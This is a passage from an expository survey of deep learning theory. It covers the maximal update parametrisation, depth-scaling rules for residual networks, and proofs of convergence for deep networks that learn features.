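The output must not change by more than order 1, so η_u can be at most order m^{2s−1}. Each input weight, and therefore each hidden activation, can then move by at most order m^{2s−1} · m^{−s} = m^{s−1}.

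With s = ½, the initial output is of order 1 and the hidden activations move by order 1/√m, which is about 0.01 for m = 10,000. With s = 1 and η_u of order m, the activations move by order 1. Larger output weights amplify the hidden neurons' movements, so the network fits the label before those neurons have moved much. Making the output weights smaller than 1/m brings no further gain, because they are trained too. By a similar calculation, their learning rate can be of order 1/m, so the first step brings them up to that size.

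### Scalings of deep networks

The same count works for deeper networks if the middle layers start with weights of order 1/√m, which preserve the size of activations and gradients. In the first hidden layer, one step moves the activations by the learning rate times the size of the output weights. In later layers, this movement gains a factor of m because each neuron has m incoming weights whose changes add up instead of cancelling. If the output weights are of order 1/m, the activations in every layer move by order 1 when the learning rate is order m in the first layer and order 1 in the middle layers.

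This choice is called the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. The table compares it with other scalings. Each entry is an exponent of m, so −½ means m^{−1/2}. The learning rates are for plain stochastic gradient descent applied directly to the weights that multiply the activations.

| Scaling | Initial size: first layer | Middle | Output | Learning rate: first layer | Middle | Output | Infinite-width behaviour |
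|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, largest stable rate | 0 | −½ | −½ | −1 | −1 | −1 | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | 0 | −½ | −½ | 0 | −1 | −1 | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, two layers | 0 | none | −1 | 1 | none | −1 | Feature learning |
| 1/m after the first layer, four or more layers | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | No learning |
| μP | 0 | −½ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Feature learning |

For two layers, μP is the same as mean-field scaling. For deeper networks, it differs from the failed 1/m rule only in the initial size of the middle weights. Training changes each middle weight by about 1/m, far less than its initial size of 1/√m. But the initial weights have random signs and largely cancel in a sum over m neurons, while the changes are aligned and add up. Both therefore contribute to the next layer at order 1.

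Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer's updates have an effect of order 1 and the initial output weights matter. A network can learn features without meeting all these conditions. With the standard initialisation, an output divided by √m and a learning rate of order 1, the later layers move, but the first layer's activations change by only about 1/m. Hajjar and colleagues found that their large first step also leads to a version of μP, in which the initial weights of the middle layers disappear after that step.

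### Fixed kernel or feature learning

Yang and Hu call a scaling stable if the activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the output explodes during training. They call it trivial if the output never changes in the limit. Their main theorem is that in the limit of every stable, non-trivial scaling, either the activations of the last hidden layer change by order 1 or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

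The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation is tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The activation matters because a two-layer linear network in which only the first layer trains has a fixed kernel even when its features move. The limit on training time matters too, because in an earlier toy model a network with a large learning rate can leave the kernel regime after a time of order log m. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

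Standard scaling leads to kernel behavior in the infinite-width limit, but ordinary networks are too narrow to match that limit. The change in the features is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the width. At a width of 1,000, 1/√m is about 0.03, so even a modest constant of proportionality makes the change noticeable.

Pretraining does not help if the kernel is fixed. The inner products between the features of different inputs then never change, so a new output layer trained on the pretrained features does no better than one trained on random features. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining also gives no advantage when the whole network is fine-tuned. They compared the kernel limit with μP on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but under μP the cities separated from the states. On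 a test of word analogies, the infinite-width μP network was more accurate than both the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its accuracy as they became wider.

Features can also move but become less useful. In *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence theorem for μP that depends on the features of different examples staying linearly independent. They measured this independence in three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the examples' features. Under the 1/m rule, the eigenvalue fell as the width grew, so the features were collapsing into fewer directions. The eigenvalue did not collapse under standard, NTK or μP scaling, and of these three only μP also changed the features substantially.

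### Tuning a small model for a large one

People use μP in practice mainly to choose hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that they fix before training. Searching for good values is practical for a small model but not for a very large one. In 2021 Yang, Hu and co-workers proposed tuning a narrow network under μP and reusing the settings in a wide one. Training under μP approaches a limit as the width grows, so two sufficiently wide networks should behave almost alike and work best with almost the same base learning rate. Simon and colleagues cite this transfer from small to large models as one way theory already helps practitioners.

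Under standard scaling, the best learning rate changes with the width m. Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest workable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/m under standard scaling but stayed constant under μP.

Language models are usually trained with a version of Adam, which changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. The learning rates therefore scale with different powers of the width m. Each neuron in a middle layer adds up m aligned changes, so the learning rate for those weights must be proportional to 1/m, while the first layer's rate stays constant. A team that tunes a model of width 256 and then trains one of width 1,984 would divide the middle layers' rate by 7.75.

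This argument does not prove that the best settings transfer. A network's behaviour may converge slowly with width, and the theory keeps the amount of training fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. The theory also keeps the depth fixed. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested μP on transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial weight size shifted with depth. With the settings that were best for two layers, adding more layers did not consistently improve results.

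### Two ways to scale depth

Transformers and other very deep networks are usually residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + c F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ = 1, …, L.

Here L is the number of blocks and c is a multiplier that may depend on L. The main candidates are c = 1/√L and c = 1/L.

At the start of training, the blocks have independent random weights, so their L contributions have random signs and add up to about c√L. With c = 1/√L, this total is of order 1, and in the limit of infinite depth the activations follow a random path from layer to layer, like a particle in Brownian motion. With c = 1/L, it is of order 1/√L, or about 0.1 for 100 blocks, so the network starts close to the identity function. In the limit, its activations follow a smooth path, the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

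Training changes the blocks in a coordinated way, so the changes add up to L times the change from one block. Each block must contribute a change of order 1/L for the final features to move by order 1. This requires the output of each F_ℓ to change by order 1 if c = 1/L, but only by order 1/√L if c = 1/√L.

Dey and colleagues show what this means for a block with two layers, using one weight for each: F(h) = w₂w₁h. If training changes the weights by δ₁ and δ₂, the block's output changes by

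(w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂) h.

The linearised block would produce the first two terms, and the third comes from changing both layers at once. With c = 1/L, the weight changes are of order 1 and all three terms are of similar size. With c = 1/√L, the weight changes are of order 1/√L, so the third term is smaller than the others by a factor of √L, or about a tenth of their size for 100 blocks and a hundredth for 10,000. Every block therefore trains lazily in the limit. The whole network still does not become linear in its weights, because each block acts on the changed output of the blocks before it.

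Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, had nevertheless recommended 1/√L. They considered every multiplier L^{−p} and found that p must be at least ½ for the activations to stay bounded at the start of training. Training can also be stable for ½ < p ≤ 1, but neighbouring layers then compute almost the same features, which they regard as a waste of depth. Only p = ½ combines feature learning with diverse features. Their positive results are for blocks with a single weight matrix, which are already linear in their weights if the nonlinearity comes before the matrix, and so have no product term to lose. In experiments on these networks, good settings carried over to networks with thousands of blocks.

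For blocks with two or more layers, as in transformers, Yang and colleagues found that the best settings changed with depth when they used a 1/√L multiplier. They concluded that no multiplier of this kind gives a fully satisfactory limit, because those that keep the features diverse make the layers within a block act additively instead of multiplicatively.

### The test on transformers

Dey and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing the rules directly. In transformers with 2 to 128 layers, all trained on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), only the 1/L rule kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable. They combine this rule with adjustments to other settings, such as weight decay, and call the combination CompleteP.

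They then trained models with about 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on 20 tokens per weight. The table gives the loss on held-out text for a wide model and a narrow, deep one of the same size.

| Multiplier | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (μP without depth scaling) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/L | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Closing even these small differences in loss by training for longer takes a lot of computation. Dey and colleagues estimate that the 1/L rule needed 12% less computation than μP to reach the same loss with 32 layers, and 34% less with 179. The rule also made narrow, deep models more competitive. With 1/L, the width could fall to 12 times the depth before the loss rose 1% above its best value, compared with 39 times under μP.

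These results do not isolate the effect of lazy blocks. Dey and colleagues tuned the settings on two-layer models and used them at every depth, so the 1/√L rule may have done worse because its blocks are lazy or because its settings were no longer the best. They suggest that these explanations are connected, since the settings that work in a shallow model depend partly on the nonlinear terms, which fade as depth grows. Even so, 1/√L did worse than no depth scaling, and the rule that was expected to waste depth on redundant features did best.

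### Very deep networks behave like wide ones

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) gives the 1/L rule a firmer mathematical basis. A residual network has two widths: the number D of values passed between blocks and the number m of neurons inside each block. Earlier work derived a limit for residual networks by letting the depth L and m go to infinity with D fixed. That seemed far from practice, where m is usually comparable to D. Chizat proves that the same limit appears when only L grows, even if each block has a single neuron.

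This works because each block changes the activations only slightly. Over a stretch of many blocks the input stays almost the same, so the random contributions of their neurons average out as if all the neurons belonged to one wide layer. If each neuron's contribution carries the factor 1/(Lm), the distance between the trained network's output and its limit is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(Lm).

The first term is the error from replacing a smooth path with L steps. The second is the error from estimating an average with Lm random neurons, so the product Lm acts as the effective width. In a small experiment with ten training examples and D = 10, the error after 100 gradient steps was close to 0.15/L + 0.22/√(Lm). For 100 blocks, this formula gives an error of about 0.024 with one neuron per block and 0.004 with 100 neurons per block.

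Chizat also identifies when the blocks become lazy. If the ratio of the factor to 1/(Lm) grows with the network, but more slowly than √(Lm), the limit is a differential equation that is linear in the weight changes, although the final output still depends on them nonlinearly. For blocks with one hidden layer, the boundary also depends on D. The initial output weights of a block, multiplied by any explicit scaling factor, should be of order √D/(Lm). Above that size, the blocks become lazy. Far below it, the output weights behave as if they started at zero, and neurons in the same block that start with the same input weights learn the same feature. When m is proportional to D, the boundary is of order 1/(L√D), which agrees with CompleteP.

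The corresponding error bound is of order 1/L + √(D/(Lm)), for networks trained with a form of gradient clipping (a cap on part of the gradient) and with m at least proportional to D. Chizat checked it on 2,100 small networks of different shapes, and it matched well as long as D was not large compared with Lm. The bounds hold for a fixed number of gradient steps, and their constants depend on that number, so they don't prove that the loss reaches its minimum.

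### The limit under 1/√L

The 1/√L rule remains of interest for one-layer blocks, but its limit is harder to analyse because the activations follow random paths. Another difficulty is that backpropagation uses the transposes of the weight matrices that produced the activations, so the gradients and features are statistically dependent. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, regard this dependence as a central obstacle to rigorous theories of feature learning.

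Yao and colleagues prove that at initialisation the effect of reusing the weights vanishes as the width grows, at a rate that does not depend on depth. During training, part of this effect remains even at infinite width. Each block contributes only order 1/L² to this part, compared with order 1/L to the main effect of training. The total over L blocks is therefore of order 1/L, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. In the limit, one can thus treat the backward pass as if it started from an independent copy of the initial weights. They also prove that training converges to the resulting equations with an error of order 1/L, provided that certain quantities do not degenerate.

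To test this, they trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 both normally and with an independent copy of the initial weights in the backward pass. The two loss curves were close even at moderate depth with the 1/√L multiplier, but stayed apart without it. If the ReLU comes after the weight matrix within a block, the block's contributions are never negative and cannot cancel, so the activations can diverge with depth despite the 1/√L factor. The theorem therefore covers blocks that apply the nonlinearity first and then a single weight matrix, which excludes the multi-layer blocks of transformers.

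## What has been proved about deep networks that learn features?

The scaling rules keep a deep network's features changing, but they do not guarantee that the training loss reaches its minimum. The mean-field proofs for two-layer networks do not carry over directly to deeper ones, because a weight in a middle layer connects two hidden neurons, while every weight in a two-layer network belongs to only one. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that a mean-field theory of deeper networks therefore needs extra information about the connections between layers.

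Theorists have proposed several models of deep networks that learn features. According to Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, there is less agreement on the right model than for two layers, and the limiting object is often complicated. In 2021 Pham and Nguyen proved a global convergence theorem for three-layer networks. Like Chizat and Bach, they assume that training converges and then prove that it converges to a global minimum. Their proof relies less on convexity than Chizat and Bach's, and shows that at any finite time the neurons are still varied enough to approximate any function.

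Residual networks allow a different limit, in which the number of layers also goes to infinity. In 2020, Lu and co-workers described such a limit in which every local minimum is global. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard later proved that gradient flow on infinitely deep residual networks converges to a global minimum if the initial training loss is small enough.

### Features that stay independent

In 2025, Chen, Yang and colleagues proved a conditional theorem for fully connected networks of any depth that are infinitely wide and use μP, the scaling under which every layer keeps learning features. They show that the features of the n training examples in each hidden layer stay linearly independent at every step, however far they have moved.

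The update of the output weights shows why independence matters. One step of gradient descent changes these weights by

−η Σ e_i h(x_i),

where h(x_i) is the feature vector of example i in the last hidden layer and e_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. For the squared loss, e_i is proportional to the residual. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, the sum is zero only when every e_i is zero. The output weights therefore cannot stop moving while any example still has an error, so if training stops, it has reached a global minimum.

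The hard part is showing that linear independence is preserved during training. The numbers that a layer passes to σ change because both the features below and the layer's own weights have changed. At infinite width, the layer's initial weights turn the changes in the features below into Gaussian terms, whose covariances equal the inner products of those changes. If some linear combination of the Gaussian terms were zero, the same combination of feature changes in the layer below would also be zero. Independence in one layer therefore carries over to the next. The proof works up through the layers for the features and back down for the gradients, then repeats this for the next training step.

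The theorem requires a smooth activation function σ for which different neurons' contributions do not cancel. Tanh, the sigmoid and SiLU meet this condition. The theorem also requires that no two inputs be perpendicular and that certain coincidences among the inputs' inner products do not occur. Inputs drawn from a continuous distribution meet both of these requirements with probability one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that training stops, meaning that the weights stay exactly constant from some step onwards, and they give no rate. Gradient descent usually approaches a minimum without reaching it. The theorem would cover that case only if the features stayed independent in the limit as well as at every finite step. In the chain of three weights with the label −1, for example, the kernel is positive at every finite time, but training still converges to a saddle. For the logistic loss,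 e_i is never zero, so the theorem implies that training never stops but doesn't show where it is heading.

The experiments behind the theorem used ten images from two classes of CIFAR-10, with widths from 8 to 4,096. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so even a linear model can fit any labels for ten of them if the images are linearly independent. Under μP, the features stayed diverse with SiLU, but with tanh their diversity gradually fell as the width grew. The theorem guarantees that the features are independent for both activations but gives no lower bound on their diversity.

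### Small gradients at finite width

Wang's theorem applies to finite networks, including transformers, that have a layer near the output with more neurons than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. That means more than 10,000 neurons for 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, and more than a billion for a million examples and 1,000 outputs. Gradient descent on such a network reaches a region where the norm of the gradient is at most ε from almost every starting point.

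The proof treats the determinant of the tangent kernel as a function of the weights and inputs. For activations such as tanh and GELU, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, so a single case in which the kernel has full rank is enough to show that it has full rank almost everywhere. The wide layer provides such a case. A gradient step could still carry many starting points into the set where the kernel loses rank. Wang rules this out by excluding a finite number of step sizes and allowing a tiny adjustment to the scale of the blocks, so that almost every start avoids this set at every step.

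This keeps the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ positive, but possibly only just. If the loss is an average over the n examples, as it is in this theorem, the argument behind the PL inequality gives

loss ≤ nε²/(2λ)

at any point where the gradient has norm ε. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 if λ = 1. If λ = 10⁻⁶ it is 50,000, which is useless when the labels are of order 1. Wang acknowledges that training may approach bad stationary points from outside the bad set, and does not claim that it always reaches a global minimum.

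Lowering ε also has a drawback, because it may require a smaller step size. The proof keeps the weights inside a ball whose radius, in the worst case, grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the step size has to suit the sharpest curvature in that ball. However, under the usual Xavier initialisation and some further assumptions about the architecture, the permitted step size depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix. It therefore need not shrink as the widest layer grows, whereas in proofs for lazy networks it usually must.

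Mu and Klabjan (2026) call Wang's width condition still highly unrealistic and drop it in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, from any starting point and on any data, if σ is smooth and each step is small enough given the current weights and loss. The smallest squared gradient norm in the first T steps is then at most of order 1/T^{1/L}, where L is the number of layers.

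This exponent comes from the growth of the curvature. In an L-layer network, a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the size of the weights bounds how fast the gradient can change. Mu and Klabjan show that this polynomial's leading term grows no faster than t^{(L−1)/L} over t steps, so the step size need not shrink faster than t^{−(L−1)/L}. Step sizes of this order add up to order T^{1/L} after T steps. Each step lowers the loss by at least a constant times the step size times the squared gradient norm, and the total decrease cannot exceed the initial loss, so the smallest squared gradient norm over the T steps is at most of order 1/T^{1/L}.

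For a network with L layers, reducing this bound tenfold takes 10^L times as many steps, or 100 times as many for two layers and ten billion for ten. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adding layers did slow convergence, and training converged faster and more stably with step sizes chosen according to the theory than with constant ones.

But a small gradient does not imply a low loss. If the two-weight network starts at its saddle, the gradient is zero, so the network satisfies the theorem's conclusion immediately but stays at a loss of ½. The weights may also grow forever while the gradient shrinks. Without a lower bound on λ, the theorem establishes stationarity but not global convergence.

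### Adding noise or changing the optimiser

In May 2026 Petit and colleagues wrote that a general theory of global training for finite nonlinear networks "remains elusive" unless it assumes lazy scaling, a start near a good solution or special structure. Five months later Tsipory and colleagues proved that the expected training loss of finite networks trained jointly with added noise falls to a positive floor.

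The proof uses an inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics. Let 1/β be the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. If the weights lie in a given set with probability p at initialisation, then, at ordinary output scales, the probability that they lie in it at any later time is at most about p^{1/β}, up to a constant. This bound is very weak when β is large. For β = 1,000, an event must have an initial probability of about e^{−7000} for the bound to stay near 0.1%. A very wide network can meet this requirement, because the probability that its kernel is badly conditioned at initialisation falls exponentially with the width.

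The floor contains a term of order n/(βλ₁), where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix of inner products between first-layer features. β must therefore be large for the floor to be low, and the width must be at least of order βn/λ₁. For n = 1,000, λ₁ = ½ and a floor of 0.01, β must be at least 200,000 and the width at least 4 × 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not prove that the features move, although it allows them to.

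Zheng and colleagues instead replace ordinary gradient descent with a Gauss-Newton-type method, which rescales the gradient so that the network's function, rather than its weights, moves in the steepest direction. Training becomes a series of small problems, each of which lowers the loss without changing the function much. They prove that a network of fixed width ends up near the global minimum if it can follow each ideal step closely enough. This assumption rules out getting stuck at a spurious minimum, where the network cannot follow the ideal step. The theorem also requires that every small change in the weights change the function. The two-weight network violates this everywhere, because a and b can change while ab stays the same.

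Generative AI has also begun to contribute to work on convergence. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (October 2026) discloses its use and states that the authors verified the claims and proofs themselves. Two-layer linear networks are a much easier setting than deep nonlinear networks because they have no spurious local minima under the squared loss.

### Training one block at a time

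Training only some of the weights avoids the circular argument that joint training leads to. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna study the network

f(x) = (1/m) Σ c_i σ(h_i(x)), with h_i(x) = (1/√D) Σ_j W_ij φ_j(x).

The φ_j are D random features computed by fixed lower layers. The output weights c_i are also fixed, each at c or −c, and gradient flow trains only the matrix W between the features and the output weights. With these scales, the h_i move by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, and in certain cases the scaling is equivalent to μP.

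Let G be the matrix of inner products between the fixed features of the training examples, divided by D. With time rescaled to suit the factor 1/m, the tangent kernel is

K_ij = c² G_ij × (the average over neurons of σ′(h(x_i)) σ′(h(x_j))).

Training can change the average but not G. For any residual r, rᵀKr is c² times the average over neurons of sᵀGs, where s is r with each entry multiplied by the neuron's slope σ′ on the corresponding example. So if σ always has a slope of at least k > 0, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least c²k² times that of G, however far W moves. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets this condition. With this bound, the residual equation implies that the training loss converges exponentially to zero.

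An ordinary ReLU has slope zero for negative inputs, so the proof must also show that enough neurons stay active on every example. It does this by showing that the fraction of active neurons cannot fall much unless the loss falls too. The argument requires a large enough c. Since c multiplies the output as the scale factor α does, a large c pushes training towards the lazy regime, though by an amount that does not depend on the width m.

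Without the fixed lower layer, G would contain the inner products of the inputs themselves and could have full rank only if n ≤ d. A wide random layer removes this restriction but requires over-parameterisation similar to that in lazy proofs. In three-layer experiments, the training loss fell exponentially, the features moved, and the test error was lower than under NTK scaling or the 1/m rule. The proof extends to deeper networks, but only the second-to-last layer is trained, so the network never learns new features from other learned features.

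*Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (Akiyama, 2025) trains all the layers without backpropagation. For each training example, the method assigns every hidden layer a target output vector. It then minimises the output error plus a penalty for each mismatch between a layer's output and its target. Each weight matrix appears in only one term of this objective, so the method can update one block at a time.

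Each round works backward from the output. The method adjusts the last hidden layer's targets to improve the prediction, then adjusts each earlier layer's targets to produce the new targets of the layer after it. If σ is strictly increasing, a layer with an invertible weight matrix can produce any activations in the range of σ from suitable inputs. The first layer's inputs are fixed, but if they are linearly independent, changing its weights can produce any targets. Akiyama proves that the objective falls below any ε > 0 after about nL log²(1/ε) gradient computations, up to further logarithmic factors.

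Linear independence again requires n ≤ d, so a linear model could already fit the data. The permitted steps for the layers above the first are also tiny, because their size contains the factor (k/2)^L, where k is again the smallest slope of σ. This factor is about 0.001 for k = ½ and five layers. The proof therefore relies mainly on the targets and the first layer to fit the data. For ReLU networks, whose activations cannot be negative, the method requires skip connections, non-negative targets and a fixed output layer.

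In an experiment with 500 examples in 600 dimensions and four hidden layers of 30 neurons, the loss fell steadily. The theorem also requires limits on the singular values of the initial weight matrices, and without them the loss stalled at about 10⁻³. Akiyama bounds the gap between expected and training loss, but the bound is uninformative for this network because it contains the factor (2m)^{L/2}, which is about 28,000.

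The finite-width theorems above allow essentially arbitrary labels, so they cannot guarantee a low expected loss. Proofs for three-layer networks trained in stages can guarantee one by restricting the target. In 2023 Nichani, Damian and Lee analysed targets with a hierarchical structure, such as a function of a quadratic function of the input. They proved that training the layers one after another learns some of these targets from fewer examples than earlier guarantees for two-layer networks required. The last stage trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem.

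### What training the layers together can add

Training each layer once and then freezing it makes the proofs easier, but the network may learn less. Allen-Zhu and Li argued in 2020 that training the layers together has an advantage they called backward feature correction. Lower layers first learn rough features, upper layers learn to use them, and the error signal from the improved upper layers then corrects the lower ones.

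A model with three trainable numbers shows the effect. The training inputs are (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1), and the target is x₁ + ½x₁². The lower layer computes a feature h = ax₁ + bx₂, and the upper layer outputs h + ch². The model fits the target exactly with a = 1, b = 0 and c = ½.

Suppose we train the lower layer first, with c = 0. The best fit is a = 1 and b = 1/6. The feature includes some of x₂, even though x₂ is irrelevant to the target, because x₂ partly compensates for the missing quadratic term on these examples. If we then freeze the lower layer and train c, the training loss cannot fall below 1/18, or about 0.056. If we instead train all three numbers from that point, the upper layer fits the quadratic term, and both b and the loss shrink to zero.

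A second round of training for the lower layer would also correct the feature here. The advantage comes from training the lower layer further after the upper one has improved, which block coordinate descent also does. A procedure that trains each layer only once cannot correct the feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training many layers together with a variant of stochastic gradient descent can exploit the effect in networks with quadratic activations. For certain polynomials built up in layers, this training reaches a low expected loss in time polynomial in the input dimension. They also proved that kernel methods cannot learn these polynomials efficiently. They did not prove that layer-by-layer training must fail on them, and observed only that no efficient method of that kind was known.

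### Are guarantees the right aim?

Some theorists doubt that convergence guarantees should be the main goal. Simon and colleagues argue for a "learning mechanics" that, like mechanics in physics, predicts measurable quantities. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They compare their approach to the ideal gas law, which is derived in the limit of infinitely many particles but describes real gases well. They expect their theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people use.

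There are good reasons to look beyond worst-case bounds. The first proofs for lazy networks require enormous widths, and their guarantees are the same for random labels as for true ones. Average-case theory has been more informative about the same lazy models. Simon and colleagues cite work that accurately predicts the expected loss of kernel regression on a given target by accounting for the structure of the inputs.

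Safran and Shamir's experiments show what theorems and experiments can each miss. With the smallest teachers that had spurious minima, training almost always succeeded. A theorem that it always succeeds would be false in this setting, and the success rate is more useful to know than that. But with the largest teachers most runs got stuck, so anyone who had extrapolated from small ones would have been badly wrong. A theorem at least states the conditions under which it holds, so users can tell when those conditions aren't met.

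Attempts at proof also uncover mistakes that experiments may miss, such as the false theorem about wide sigmoid networks that Ding and colleagues refuted. The hardness results show that no efficient method can learn every small network, so any law about typical training must hold for some targets and fail for others. Finding the condition that separates the two groups of targets is partly a mathematical problem.

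Guarantees can also be useful in practice. Someone who relies on a single training run, for example to solve a differential equation, may want to know beforehand that it will succeed, and some recent theorems give width conditions that can be checked before training. Theory aimed at guarantees also produced the step-size rule that Mu and Klabjan tested on CIFAR-10. Simon and colleagues themselves want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. A bound on the training loss would contribute little to that goal by itself, because a network with zero training loss can still behave badly on new inputs.

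A theorem can be rigorous and still describe typical random initialisations rather than the worst one, as the μP theorem of Chen, Yang and colleagues does. Glasgow and Bruna's theorem for two-layer networks goes further towards combining proof with experiment, because researchers can train very wide networks to test its assumption about how fast the loss falls.
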